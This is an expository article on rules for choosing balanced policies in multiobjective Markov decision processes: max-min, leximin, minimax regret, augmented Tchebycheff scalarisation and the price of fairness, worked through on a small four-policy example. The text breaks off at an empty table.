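# Rules for choosing balanced policies for several agents: max-min, augmented Tchebycheff, OWA and WOWA

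## What is being chosen when one policy pays several agents?

Many systems make a series of decisions that affect several parties. The controls of an office building set the temperature for every tenant, and a traffic light schedule can shorten the wait on one road by lengthening it on another. Multi-objective sequential decision-making, a field shared by operations research and artificial intelligence, studies how to plan such decisions when each one affects the next and chance plays a part. An ordinary planning problem scores each plan with a single number, but here each plan yields a list of results, one per party. Most of these lists have no natural order, because a plan can be better for one tenant and worse for another. Researchers therefore add a rule that turns each list into one number. Many of these rules aim for balance between the parties, but they define balance differently.

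The agents here only receive rewards, while a single controller takes every action. The same mathematics applies to one decision maker with several criteria, such as cost, time and energy use.

### One controller, several rewards

Planning under chance is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the controller is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability p(s,a,s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process never ends, so a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, keeps the total reward finite by multiplying a reward received t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

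A policy fixes how the controller behaves in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A randomised policy assigns probabilities π(s,a) to the actions, and the controller draws one of them. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted total reward, and it satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s,a,s′) V(s′) ],

that is, the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. With a single reward the controller never needs to randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the name "fundamental theorem of MDPs" to a result which includes this fact: some deterministic policy is best from every starting state at once.

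To model several agents, Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, replace the reward with a vector r(s,a) = (r₁(s,a), …, rₙ(s,a)) that has one entry per agent. The equation above then holds entry by entry, and the model becomes a multiobjective MDP. The agents share the states, actions and transition probabilities, and only their rewards differ. This model is easy to confuse with the multiagent MDP, in which several agents act independently towards one common reward. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses the same multiobjective set-up, where each agent's reward function can reflect that agent's values, priorities or subjective beliefs.

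Averaging V over the starting states, weighted by the probability μ(s) of starting in each state s, gives one number per agent. These numbers form the policy's value vector, v = (v₁, …, vₙ). As far as the agents' interests go, choosing a policy means choosing a value vector, so it helps to know which vectors are achievable.

### The outcomes within reach

The value equation is a poor tool for surveying them. A policy's value involves products of the probabilities that it uses in different states, and such expressions are awkward to optimise. A change of variables removes the products. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action a in state s. These numbers are the state-action frequencies, and they must obey one bookkeeping constraint per state:

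Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ Σₐ x(s′,a) p(s′,a,s), with every x(s,a) ≥ 0.

On the left is the discounted time spent in s. On the right is the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states. Adding the constraints over all states shows that the frequencies always sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Agent i's value is now a plain weighted total,

vᵢ = Σₛ Σₐ rᵢ(s,a) x(s,a),

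with no products of unknowns. Anyone who has the frequencies can recover a policy from them by dividing: π(s,a) is x(s,a) over the total for state s. (In a state that the process never visits, any action will do.) Constraints and values are both linear, so maximising one agent's value, or any weighted total of the agents' values, is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Perny and Weng (2010), in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, trace the version with several objectives to a 1977 paper by Viswanathan, Aggarwal and Nair.

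Because there are finitely many constraints, all linear, and the set is bounded, the frequencies that satisfy them form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. A corner of this polytope has at most as many non-zero frequencies as there are constraints, so at most one per state on average. Every visited state has at least one, so at a corner each visited state uses exactly one action and the policy is deterministic.

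Because values are linear in the frequencies, the set of attainable value vectors is a linear image of this polytope, and so is also a convex polytope. Grand-Clément proves that it is the convex hull of the value vectors of the deterministic policies, so randomised policies can reach exactly the weighted averages of those vectors. Policies that also depend on the past cannot reach any other value vectors. Each corner of the value polytope is the value vector of a deterministic policy, though a deterministic policy's value vector may also lie on an edge or in the interior. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the same geometry for average cost per step instead of a discounted total.

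All this depends on the agents sharing one set of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = 1/2 and two models of the world in which the effects of two actions are swapped. A controller without memory can reach only a curve of value vectors from (0,4) to (1,0), while one with memory can reach a quadrilateral that includes the point (1,2), which is off the curve. When agents disagree about how the world works, rather than what they want from it, finding the best policy becomes NP-hard even for an equally weighted sum of their values, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

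### What Pareto optimality leaves open

A value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and strictly better for at least one, so it is hard to dispute that the first is better. A value vector is Pareto-optimal if no feasible vector dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal vectors.

Which reward vectors are feasible depends on which policies are allowed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) adapts an example by D. J. White with one state and three actions, which give two agents rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10,10), and neither of the other actions dominates this when always taken. Choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss yields (15,15) in expectation, which does dominate it. Strictly alternating between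 them yields about (15.8, 14.2), which also dominates it. Randomising over actions gains nothing over the best action in a single-reward MDP, but here it reaches vectors that no fixed choice attains, which is why *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) takes randomised policies as its basic class.

A very large number of value vectors may remain after the dominated ones are discarded. Perny and colleagues show this with a chain of decisions adapted from the literature on shortest paths. The chain has states 0 to N, and in each state before the last the controller chooses Up or Down and moves on one step. In state i, Up gives the first agent a reward of 2^i and Down gives the second agent 2^i. The chain ends, so the rewards need no discounting. With N = 3, the rewards are 1, 2 and 4. Each whole number from 0 to 7 is a sum of some of these in exactly one way, so the first agent can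 receive any total x from 0 to 7, and the second receives 7 − x. In general there are 2^N different value vectors, (x, 2^N − 1 − x), and all of them are Pareto-optimal because any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

At N = 20 that makes 1,048,576 vectors from 21 states. Pareto dominance ranks none of them above any other. The outcome in which one agent takes everything stands level with the near-even split. Perny and colleagues also show how to thin out such a set. If the planner accepts a tolerance of 10 per cent, so that for every vector in the set some vector on a shorter list comes within a factor of 1.1 for each agent, 146 vectors suffice. This helps with computing time and storage. It does not help with the choice, since the short list still runs from one extreme to the other. (Lorenz dominance, a stricter comparison that builds in some concern for equality, leaves only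 the two most even splits.)

### Why adding up does not balance

To go further, the planner needs to rank policies with a scalarising function ψ, which turns a value vector into one number, ψ(v₁, …, vₙ). Roijers and colleagues require little of ψ beyond monotonicity, meaning that the number should rise if one agent gains and no agent loses. Changing ψ doesn't change the constraints on the frequencies, so the method above works for many choices of ψ. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which gives each agent a cost instead of a reward, obtains a convex program over the frequencies whenever the function that combines the costs is convex.

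The obvious rule is to maximize the weighted sum λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, with positive weights. Because expectation and weighted sums are both linear, the planner can give each action the single reward λ₁r₁(s,a) + … + λₙrₙ(s,a) and then solve an ordinary MDP. In some problems, the weighted sum is also the right objective. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that extracts several minerals and sells them at market prices. With those prices as weights, the weighted sum is the company's revenue, so extra output of one mineral can make up for a shortfall in another.

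It is doubtful whether one agent's gain can compensate for another's loss. Suppose two agents can receive (10,0), (0,10) or (5,5). A weighted sum with weights λ₁ and λ₂ gives these vectors scores of 10λ₁, 10λ₂ and 5λ₁ + 5λ₂. The third score is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and no weights rank (5,5) strictly above both alternatives. If the weights differ, one of the unequal vectors wins, and if they are equal, all three tie. A slightly worse even option, such as (4,4), would lose under every set of weights, because when the weights add up to 1 it scores 4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5.

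A theorem in Grand-Clément's notes shows that when the attainable vectors form a polytope, every Pareto-optimal vector maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, but other vectors may tie with it. For example, (5,5) maximises the equally weighted sum, along with every other point on the segment from (10,0) to (0,10). On the chain of Perny and colleagues, with unequal weights, however close, the optimum gives everything to one agent, and with equal weights all 2^N vectors tie. So a planner can always find weights that make a given balanced vector optimal, but may find none that make it the only optimum.

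Perny and Weng tested how much this matters on a robot moving about a grid, with γ = 0.9 and two criteria in place of two agents. For each state and action, they drew one criterion's reward from the range 0 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1, so that the two usually conflicted. Over 100 random instances, the weighted sum produced a poor compromise in most cases and sometimes a balanced result by luck. They show the results in a scatter plot without measuring imbalance, and they chose the rewards to conflict, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a weighted sum fails on real problems. Their explanation, which does not depend on the experiment, is that a weighted sum is "fully compensatory", so a large enough gain for one party cancels any loss to another. They add that good balanced solutions generally require randomised policies, whereas a deterministic policy can always maximise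 a weighted sum.

### Four policies for three agents

A small example lets us compare rules on the same numbers. The controller chooses once, at the start, among four actions. Each action leads to its own state, where the process stays, and gives each of three agents a reward that is constant over time, starting at the first step. With γ = 0.9, each agent's value is ten times its reward per step.

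| Policy | Rewards per step | Value vector | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.0, 0.1) | (12, 10, 1) | 23 |
| B | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | (7, 7, 7) | 21 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6, 0.8) | (8, 6, 8) | 22 |
| D | (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) | (8, 7, 6) | 21 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal as long as the controller must pick one action outright, because none of them dominates another. Policy A gives the first agent 12 and policy C gives the third agent 8, in each case more than any other policy does. Policy B gives the third agent more than A (1) or D (6) does, and the second agent more than C (6) does. Policy D gives more than A to the third agent, more than B to the first and more than C to the second.

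Policy D is no longer on the Pareto front once lotteries are allowed. Choosing A with probability 1/8, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 3/8 gives the agents (8, 7, 6.625), which matches D for the first two agents and is better for the third. D is still a corner of the value polytope, as A, B and C are. But for any positive weights, the lottery has a higher weighted sum than D, and so does at least one of A, B and C, so maximizing the weighted sum never selects D.

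Maximizing the equally weighted sum selects A, which totals 23, against 22 for C and 21 for B and D. Compared with C, policy A gives the first two agents four more each and the third agent seven less, for a net gain of one.

Other weights can lead the planner to choose B, the perfectly even policy. With weights 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 on the three agents, B scores 7, C 6.9, D 6.65 and A 6.5. B wins because almost all the weight is on the second and third agents and A is bad for the third, not because B is even. The same planner would score a policy worth (1, 12, 10) at 10.65 and prefer it to B. That policy has the same values as A in a different order, so it is just as lopsided.

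A rule for balance has to take account of how the agents' values compare with one another, and a fixed set of weights on the agents can't do this. Perny and colleagues mention max-min, which depends only on the worst-off agent's value, the augmented Tchebycheff function, which measures how far each agent falls short of a target, and WOWA, a weighted average that takes account of each agent's rank. They object that each expresses a very specific idea of fairness, which only precise information about preferences could justify. A planner facing the four policies therefore has to decide which further rule to use and why.

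## What does max-min choose, and what would justify it?

Max-min scores each policy by the value its worst-off agent gets and picks the policy with the highest score. The worst-off agent can differ between policies. In the four-policy menu, the smallest values are 1 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 6 for D, so max-min picks B. Unlike a rule with fixed weights on the agents, max-min ignores which agent gets which value. For example, a policy worth (1, 12, 10) scores 1, as A does.

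The smallest of several numbers is not a linear function of them, but a linear program can still maximise it. The planner keeps the state-action frequencies and their bookkeeping constraints, adds one new variable z, and solves

maximise z subject to z ≤ vᵢ for every agent i.

Only these constraints limit z, so at the optimum it equals the smallest vᵢ. On the menu, the frequencies reduce to the probabilities of choosing each policy, and the solution puts probability 1 on B, with z = 7. No lottery gives every agent more than 7, because the second agent exceeds 7 only if the probability of C is less than three times that of A, while the third exceeds 7 only if it is more than six times that of A.

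Ogryczak (2005) proves in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* that if a perfectly equal vector is Pareto-optimal, it is the only max-min solution. This result covers B. Any other max-min solution would give every agent at least the common value and some agent more, so it would dominate the equal vector. Many problems have no such vector, and then several policies can tie under max-min, including dominated ones.

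### An opponent who chooses the weights

Max-min can also be described as a game. The planner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks non-negative weights on the agents that sum to 1, to minimize the weighted sum of the agents' values. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the worst-off agent, so the weighted sum equals the smallest value. A planner who expects this chooses the max-min policy.

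When the planner may use lotteries, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the opponent does equally well by moving first. So there are weights under which no policy scores more than the max-min value. On the menu, the weights 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 from the previous section have this property, since B scores 7 and the other three policies score less. Equal weights would be worse for the opponent, because the planner could choose A and score 23/3, or about 7.67.

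With the weights fixed, the planner faces an ordinary MDP, so solving the game is also a way to compute the max-min policy. Grand-Clément connects this kind of worst-case weighting with robust MDPs, in which an adversary controls the uncertain parts of the model.

The game also suggests a reason for using max-min that has little to do with fairness. A planner who has no idea how much each agent should count might want a guarantee that holds for all possible weights, and max-min gives the best one. This argument depends on treating extreme weights as possible, including those that ignore all agents but one. If the planner is instead sure that each agent's weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, C's lowest possible score is 7.2, compared with 7 for B and 6.8 for A and D. C is then the cautious choice among the four.

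### What Rawls proposed

Engineers who use max-min often cite the philosopher John Rawls. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* restates his difference principle as the claim that inequalities in wealth, income and position should improve, and ideally maximise, the life situation of the least advantaged group. Rawls's theory also has a separate principle that protects liberties such as speech, conscience and the vote, and a clause that requires offices to be open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

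Max-min over value vectors has the same form as this principle but different content. Rawls compared the prospects of social groups under different ways of organising a society, and measured them by goods such as income. The tenants of an overheated office may have a complaint, but the difference principle was not written to settle it. Someone can consistently accept Rawls's theory and reject max-min for thermostats, or the reverse.

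The game reading makes it easy to confuse two uses of "maximin" that Rawls (1974) distinguished in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. Economists use the word both for a standard of distributive equity and for a rule of choice under uncertainty, which tells a person to judge each option by its worst possible result. Rawls called these "two very different things" and set out to defend the equity standard without relying on the rule for uncertainty. His reasons for the equity standard therefore don't support the cautious planner of the previous paragraphs, and a planner can care about the worst-off agent without being cautious.

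### Why a small axiom leads to absolute priority

Economists have looked for simpler principles that would imply priority for the worst off. The best-known result concerns leximin, which refines max-min by breaking ties with the second-smallest value, then the third, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that leximin is the only rule that meets four conditions, using an argument they credit to the economist Peter Hammond.

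- **Independence:** the ranking of two options depends only on the agents' utilities under those two options.
- **Strong Pareto:** an option that is better for someone and worse for no one ranks higher.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the agents' names changes nothing.
- **Equity:** suppose only two agents are affected by the choice, they disagree, and one of them is worse off than the other under both options. The option which that agent prefers then ranks higher.

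Max-min's ranking depends mostly on the equity condition, as a comparison of A = (12, 10, 1) with B = (7, 7, 7) shows. Taking 5 from the first agent in A and giving 0.1 to the third produces (7, 10, 1.1). The second agent is unaffected and the third is still worse off than the first, so the new vector ranks above A under the equity condition. Taking 3 from the second agent and giving another 0.1 to the third produces (7, 7, 1.2), which ranks higher again for the same reason. B ranks above (7, 7, 1.2) by strong Pareto, and therefore above A.

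In the process, the other two agents gave up 8 units so that the third could gain 0.2. The equity condition depends only on who is worse off, not on how much anyone gains or loses, so the third agent's gain could have been a thousandth of that size. With a thousand better-off agents instead of two, the planner could repeat the step a thousand times. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the condition "extremist equity" and point out that it has its full effect only when the worst-off person is in conflict with everyone else.

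*Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows that this extension from two people to many is not unique to leximin. If a rule must handle all possible welfare functions and satisfy independence, and it meets one of several standards of equity in two-person conflicts, then it must meet that standard in every choice. The dispute over leximin therefore comes down to the two-person case. Many readers will agree that the worse-off agent should win when the stakes are similar. Far fewer will agree when the worse-off agent gains 0.1 and the other loses 5, yet the condition treats both cases the same, so it already assumes for two people the absolute priority it is supposed to justify.

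d'Aspremont and Gevers offer a second route, which replaces the equity condition with an assumption about information. Suppose the planner can tell which of two agents is better off but cannot compare the sizes of their gains. Suppose also that agents who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking. Together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, these assumptions leave two possibilities for a conflict between two people: the worse-off one always wins, or the better-off one always does. Ruling out systematic favour to the better off leaves leximin. If the planner can compare gains but not levels, the same three basic conditions lead to the plain sum of utilities.

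This route suits a planner who has only rankings. It is harder to apply to a multiobjective MDP, where values are expected totals and differences in reward are therefore meaningful. If the agents' rewards share a unit, an assumption questioned in a later section, the planner can compare gains as well as levels. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that a planner who allows any comparisons between people would naturally allow both kinds. They leave open which other rules would then remain.

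### What the smallest value leaves out

Max-min ranks outcomes only by what the worst-off agent gets. It treats (1, 0) and (10, 0) as equally good, although the second is nine units better for one agent and no worse for the other. Ogryczak describes a practical case in which a planner assigns clients to service centres and one client lives far from all of them. That client has the worst service under every plan, so once that client's service is as good as possible, max-min gives no guidance on how to serve the others.

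Sharing among the better-off agents also makes no difference under max-min. Moving one unit from the first agent to the second in A gives (11, 11, 1), which is more equal, but the smallest value is still 1. Most definitions of fairness would count the transfer as an improvement.

Leximin avoids these problems. It ranks (10, 0) above (1, 0) and (11, 11, 1) above A. On the menu it separates C and D, which tie at 6 under max-min, because the second-smallest value is 8 in C and 7 in D. Its ranking is B, C, D, A. With lotteries allowed, a planner can find the leximin vector by solving linear programs in rounds. The first round finds the max-min value and the agents who cannot rise above it without pushing someone else below it. The planner fixes those agents at that value, then maximises the smallest value among the rest, repeating this until every agent is fixed. Each round fixes at least one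 agent, so there are at most as many rounds as agents.

Leximin removes max-min's indifference to the better off, but it is less stable. It ranks (0, 10) above (0, 1) but (−0.001, 10) below (0, 1), so an error in the third decimal place of one estimate can reverse the order of two policies, however much the other agent has at stake. Max-min is continuous, which means that small enough changes in the values cannot reverse a strict preference. *A characterization of the maximin social ordering* (Miyagishima, 2010) uses continuity to separate the two rules. It shows that max-min follows from continuity, Hammond's equity axiom and the weak Pareto principle, which requires only that an option better for everyone rank higher. The equity axiom must take a weaker form, in which the option preferred by the worse-off agent ranks at least as high, because max-min can tie the two options when a third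 agent is poorer than both. Since controllers work with estimated values, max-min's indifference to the better off may be more acceptable in practice than in theory.

Max-min also ignores the best result each agent could have had, and leximin does not fix this. Suppose one agent could get 10 if the policy served it alone and the other could get 6. Max-min and leximin both prefer (6, 6) to (8, 4). But under (6, 6) the second agent gets its best result and the first falls 4 short, while under (8, 4) each falls 2 short. Someone who thinks fairness means equal sacrifice will prefer (8, 4). To accommodate this view, the planner has to replace each agent's value with its regret, the distance from that agent's own best result.

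Leximin also gives absolute priority to the worst-off agent. Ogryczak compares (0.01, 1) with (0.02, 0.02). Max-min and leximin both choose the second, although moving to it from the first gains one agent 0.01 and loses the other 0.98. Proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the values, chooses the first. Ogryczak does not present either answer as the correct one, since both are consistent with preferring more to less and approving of transfers to the worse off.

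### How much total value a planner may give up

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines the price of fairness as the fraction of the largest possible total lost by choosing a fair outcome. On the menu, max-min chooses B, which totals 21, while A totals 23, so the price of fairness is 2/23, or about 9 per cent.

They also ask how large the price can be in the worst case. Their analysis assumes that the set of attainable utilities is convex and bounded and that utilities are never negative. The value vectors of a multiobjective MDP meet these assumptions if randomised policies are allowed and rewards are not negative. When all n agents have the same best attainable utility, the price of max-min is at most

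1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

This is about 11 per cent for two agents, 25 per cent for three and 67 per cent for ten.

A small example shows how such losses arise. Suppose three agents can each have a utility between 0 and 1, subject to u₁ + u₂ + 0.1u₃ ≤ 1. Max-min gives all three the same utility, 1/2.1 or about 0.48, for a total of 1.43, because giving the third agent more would take a little from the other two. The largest possible total is 1.9, reached, for example, when the third agent has 1 and the others have 0.45 each. Max-min therefore gives up 24.8 per cent of the largest total, close to the limit for three agents, to spare each of the other two a loss of about 0.03.

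When the agents' best attainable utilities differ, Bertsimas and colleagues apply max-min to each agent's utility as a fraction of its own maximum. Without this adjustment, max-min can give up nearly all of the total utility, even with two agents. If the planner can choose (100, 0), (1, 1) or any lottery between them, plain max-min picks (1, 1) and gives up 98 per cent of the total. The adjusted version picks a nearly even lottery and gives up about 49 per cent.

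*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the 2011 bound for unequal maxima is generally too pessimistic and replaces it with the exact worst case. As the number of agents n grows, the share of the total that the planner is guaranteed to keep shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas the older bound allowed it to shrink like 1/n². The price of fairness can be highest when one agent could gain a great deal and all the others very little. The paper also notes that planners cannot always rescale the problem to make the maxima equal. In allocating donor kidneys, for example, they measure each patient's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which mean the same thing for everyone.

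These are worst-case limits, and the loss on a particular problem may be much smaller. Solving the problem both ways and comparing the totals shows the actual loss.

### Adding back a little of the total

Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), made that comparison for a modified version of max-min. Their rule, regularised maximin fairness, chooses the policy that maximises

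minᵢ vᵢ + (ε/n) Σᵢ vᵢ,

where ε is a very small positive number. The sum is there to break ties. If one policy dominated another, it would have at least as large a minimum and a strictly larger sum, so the chosen policy is always Pareto-optimal. The rule differs from leximin, however. It ranks (1, 2, 10) above (1, 5, 6) because the total is higher, while leximin prefers the second vector, and it is indifferent between A and the more equal (11, 11, 1).

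Zhang and Shah mention that a planner may use a larger ε to give up some balance for a higher total. Among the four policies on the menu, the rule chooses B when ε is below 3, C when it is between 3 and 15, and A when it is above 15. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these ranges, so a planner who sets ε at 5 is making a judgement about how much the total matters.

A linear program solves the regularised problem directly but becomes too large when there are many states and actions, so Zhang and Shah use the game against an opponent. Their algorithm starts with a few policies and a few agents, and solves the small game in which the planner mixes the policies and the opponent mixes the agents. It then checks whether either side could do better with a policy or agent left out of the game. To check the planner's side, it solves an ordinary MDP whose reward is a weighted sum of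 the agents' rewards, with weights set by the opponent's mix. To check the opponent's side, it finds the agent with the lowest value under the planner's mix. The algorithm adds any policy or agent that gives an improvement and repeats until there are none.

They tested it on a simulated factory in which a product passes through a line of work cells. Each cell is an agent, and its reward is the number of partly finished products it processes. The controller can move workers or other resources between neighbouring cells, and each cell's workload changes at random. The values below are for four cells, 20 units of resource and a discount factor of 0.95. The first column shows the policy in which no cell gives resources away, which is an equilibrium if each cell maximizes only its own reward.

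| Cell | No transfers | Largest total | Regularised max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180.41 | 117.44 | 250.59 |
| 2 | 198.45 | 184.20 | 250.59 |
| 3 | 216.49 | 290.69 | 250.59 |
| 4 | 234.53 | 444.08 | 250.59 |
| Total | 829.88 | 1,036.41 | 1,002.36 |

Maximising the total gave the fourth cell almost four times as much as the first. The max-min policy made all four equal, more than doubled the first cell's value and reduced the total by 3.3 per cent. Every cell also did better than without transfers. Zhang and Shah report similar results for other problem sizes. All their problems came from the same simulated factory, so the loss in the total may be small because resources move easily along that factory's line.

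The game-based method solved this problem in 35 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the linear program, but its worst-off cell received 239.87 instead of 250.59 because it solved each MDP approximately. On the largest problem, with six cells and about 50 million state-action combinations, it took 43 minutes, and Zhang and Shah report no result for the linear program.

In the factory, max-min also has a justification that doesn't rely on Rawls or Hammond. A production line moves at the pace of its slowest cell, so raising the smallest value can raise output, whether or not the cells deserve equal treatment. This justification is imperfect because the rule equalises expected totals over the whole future, and two cells that take turns being slow could have equal totals while holding up the line at every step.

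## What changes when each agent is measured against its own best result?

Max-min ranks policies by how much the worst-off agent gets. A planner can instead compare each agent's value with the best value it could get if the policy served only that agent. The vector of these best values is called the ideal point. On the four-policy menu it is (12, 10, 8), because the first two agents do best under A and the third does best under C. An agent's regret is its ideal value minus the value it gets.

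| Policy | Value vector | Regrets | Largest regret | Sum of regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 10, 1) | (0, 0, 7) | 7 | 7 |
| B | (7, 7, 7) | (5, 3, 1) | 5 | 9 |
| C | (8, 6, 8) | (4, 4, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| D | (8, 7, 6) | (4, 3, 2) | 4 | 9 |

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so C and D tie at 4. B, the max-min choice, comes third because it leaves the first agent 5 below its best result of 12.

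If the controller may use lotteries, it can do better than 4. Choosing A with probability 4/11 and C with probability 7/11 gives values of about (9.45, 7.45, 5.45), which puts every agent 2.55 below its ideal. The sacrifices are equal, but the agent with the lowest ideal still ends up with the least. Someone who judges fairness by results will object, especially if the third agent's ideal is low because of some disadvantage, which the rule then carries into the outcome. A defender of the rule can reply that no agent has a complaint about missing a value that no policy could have given it.

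Minimax regret began as a rule for one person facing uncertainty. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (2023) lists it as the Savage criterion, after the statistician Leonard Savage. In the definition used in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015), the person compares the result of an act in each possible state of the world with the best result that any act on the menu would have given in that state, and then picks the act with the smallest worst gap. Replacing the states with agents gives the rule above. (Because regret depends on what else is on the menu, adding an option can change the choice, a problem for a later section.)

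The two uses are connected. Suppose a planner wants to maximise a weighted sum of values but knows only that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For any given weights, the loss from choosing a policy is the best available weighted sum minus the policy's own. This loss is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest when one agent has all the weight, and there it equals that agent's regret. A planner who chooses D therefore loses at most 4 whatever the weights are, while one who chooses B could lose 5. Like the similar argument for max-min, this one works only if the planner treats extreme weights as real possibilities.

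### Distance from a reference point

In the 1970s, some operations researchers arrived at the same arithmetic through geometry when they developed compromise programming, which picks the feasible outcome closest to the ideal point. The answer depends on how the planner measures distance. Minimising the sum of the regrets is the same as maximising total value, and it picks A. Straight-line distance picks D, whose squared regrets sum to 29, against 32 for C, 35 for B and 49 for A. The Tchebycheff distance, which is the largest single regret, gives the tie between C and D. It is named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, whose name has several spellings in English.

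Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, trace the use of this distance for choosing among Pareto-optimal solutions to Bowman in 1976 and to Steuer and Choo in 1983. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, showed that any point, attainable or not, can replace the ideal as the reference, so the planner can steer the choice by moving the point instead of adjusting weights. He preferred this because, as he argued in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (1979), decision makers tend to think in terms of goals or desirable levels, not utilities. Max-min is a special case of this approach in which every agent has the same reference value and the same weight.

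These methods were interactive search tools. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, explain that the approach does not necessarily seek an optimum under any utility function. The computer proposes a Pareto-optimal solution, the user responds with a new reference point, and this repeats until the user is satisfied. *A Combined Tchebycheff/Aspiration Criterion Vector Interactive Multiobjective Programming Procedure* combines Steuer and Choo's method with Wierzbicki's and is also interactive, using Tchebycheff distances in the early rounds to find promising regions. Perny and Weng, who brought the technique to multiobjective MDPs, instead run it once and take the answer as the best compromise. The reference point and weights must then replace the judgement a person used to make in each round.

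### Why the function has a second term

The function that Perny and Weng minimise is the augmented Tchebycheff function,

f(v) = maxᵢ λᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ) + ε Σᵢ λᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ),

where Iᵢ is agent i's ideal value, the λᵢ are positive weights and ε is a very small positive number. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) credits the second term to Steuer and Choo.

The first term alone, like max-min, can give a policy the same score as one that dominates it. The sum prevents this, as it does in Zhang and Shah's rule. If one policy dominates another, its maximum is no larger and, because all the weights are positive, its sum is strictly smaller, so its value of f is lower. Every policy that minimises f is therefore Pareto-optimal.

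Perny and Weng take the absolute value of each difference. This changes nothing at the ideal point, because no agent can exceed its ideal, but it can change the ranking when the target is lower. If the target is 5 for each of two agents, absolute distances rank (5, 5) above (7, 6) because they count a surplus as a shortfall. Without the absolute values, the proof works for any reference point, in line with Wierzbicki's result.

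On the menu, with every weight set to 1, C scores 4 + 8ε and D scores 4 + 9ε, so the sum breaks the tie in favour of C. A scores 7 + 7ε and overtakes C only when ε exceeds 3. Values used in practice are far smaller. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for criteria scaled from 0 to 1, so that the sum does little except break ties. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* warns that ε is hard to choose in general. A value that is too large changes the rule, and one that is too small is lost in the solver's rounding error.

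With two agents and without the sum, the outcomes that share a score form an L, with its corner where the two weighted regrets are equal. Moving away from the corner along either arm helps one agent but leaves the score the same, because the other agent's weighted regret is larger. Adding the sum tilts the arms slightly. When the smaller weighted regret falls by 1, the larger can rise by ε/(1 + ε) without changing the score, or about 0.001 if ε is 0.001. Under a weighted sum, the outcomes that share a score lie on a straight line, and the exchange is one for one. Raising ε opens the corner of the L until it is almost straight.

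Minimising f over randomised policies is a linear program. The planner first solves one ordinary MDP per agent to find the ideal point, then keeps the state-action frequencies and their bookkeeping constraints and solves

minimise z + ε Σᵢ λᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ) subject to z ≥ λᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ) for every agent i.

This adds one variable and one constraint per agent to the program for an ordinary MDP. On the menu, with equal weights and a small ε, the solution is the lottery that leaves every agent 2.55 short of its own best result.

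### Scaling regrets by what each agent stands to lose

So far a unit of regret has counted the same for every agent. Perny and Weng instead measure it against the range of outcomes that each agent faces. The bottom of that range comes from the nadir point, the vector of the worst value each agent gets in any Pareto-optimal vector. If Nᵢ is agent i's nadir value, they set

λᵢ = wᵢ / (Iᵢ − Nᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight the planner wants to give the agent. When wᵢ is 1, a weighted regret of 1 means that the agent has fallen all the way from its ideal to its nadir. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) scales its objectives in the same way, to stop one of them from dominating the others.

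On the menu the nadir is (7, 6, 1), since the first agent does worst under B, the second under C and the third under A. In larger problems the exact nadir is hard to find because it depends on the whole Pareto front. Perny and Weng approximate it by taking each agent's lowest value among the policies that are best for at least one agent, which needs little extra computation once the planner has the ideal point. Here those policies are A and C, so the approximation is (8, 6, 1) and misses the 7 that the first agent gets under B. The table shows how much this matters when the controller must pick one policy outright.

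| Weights | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
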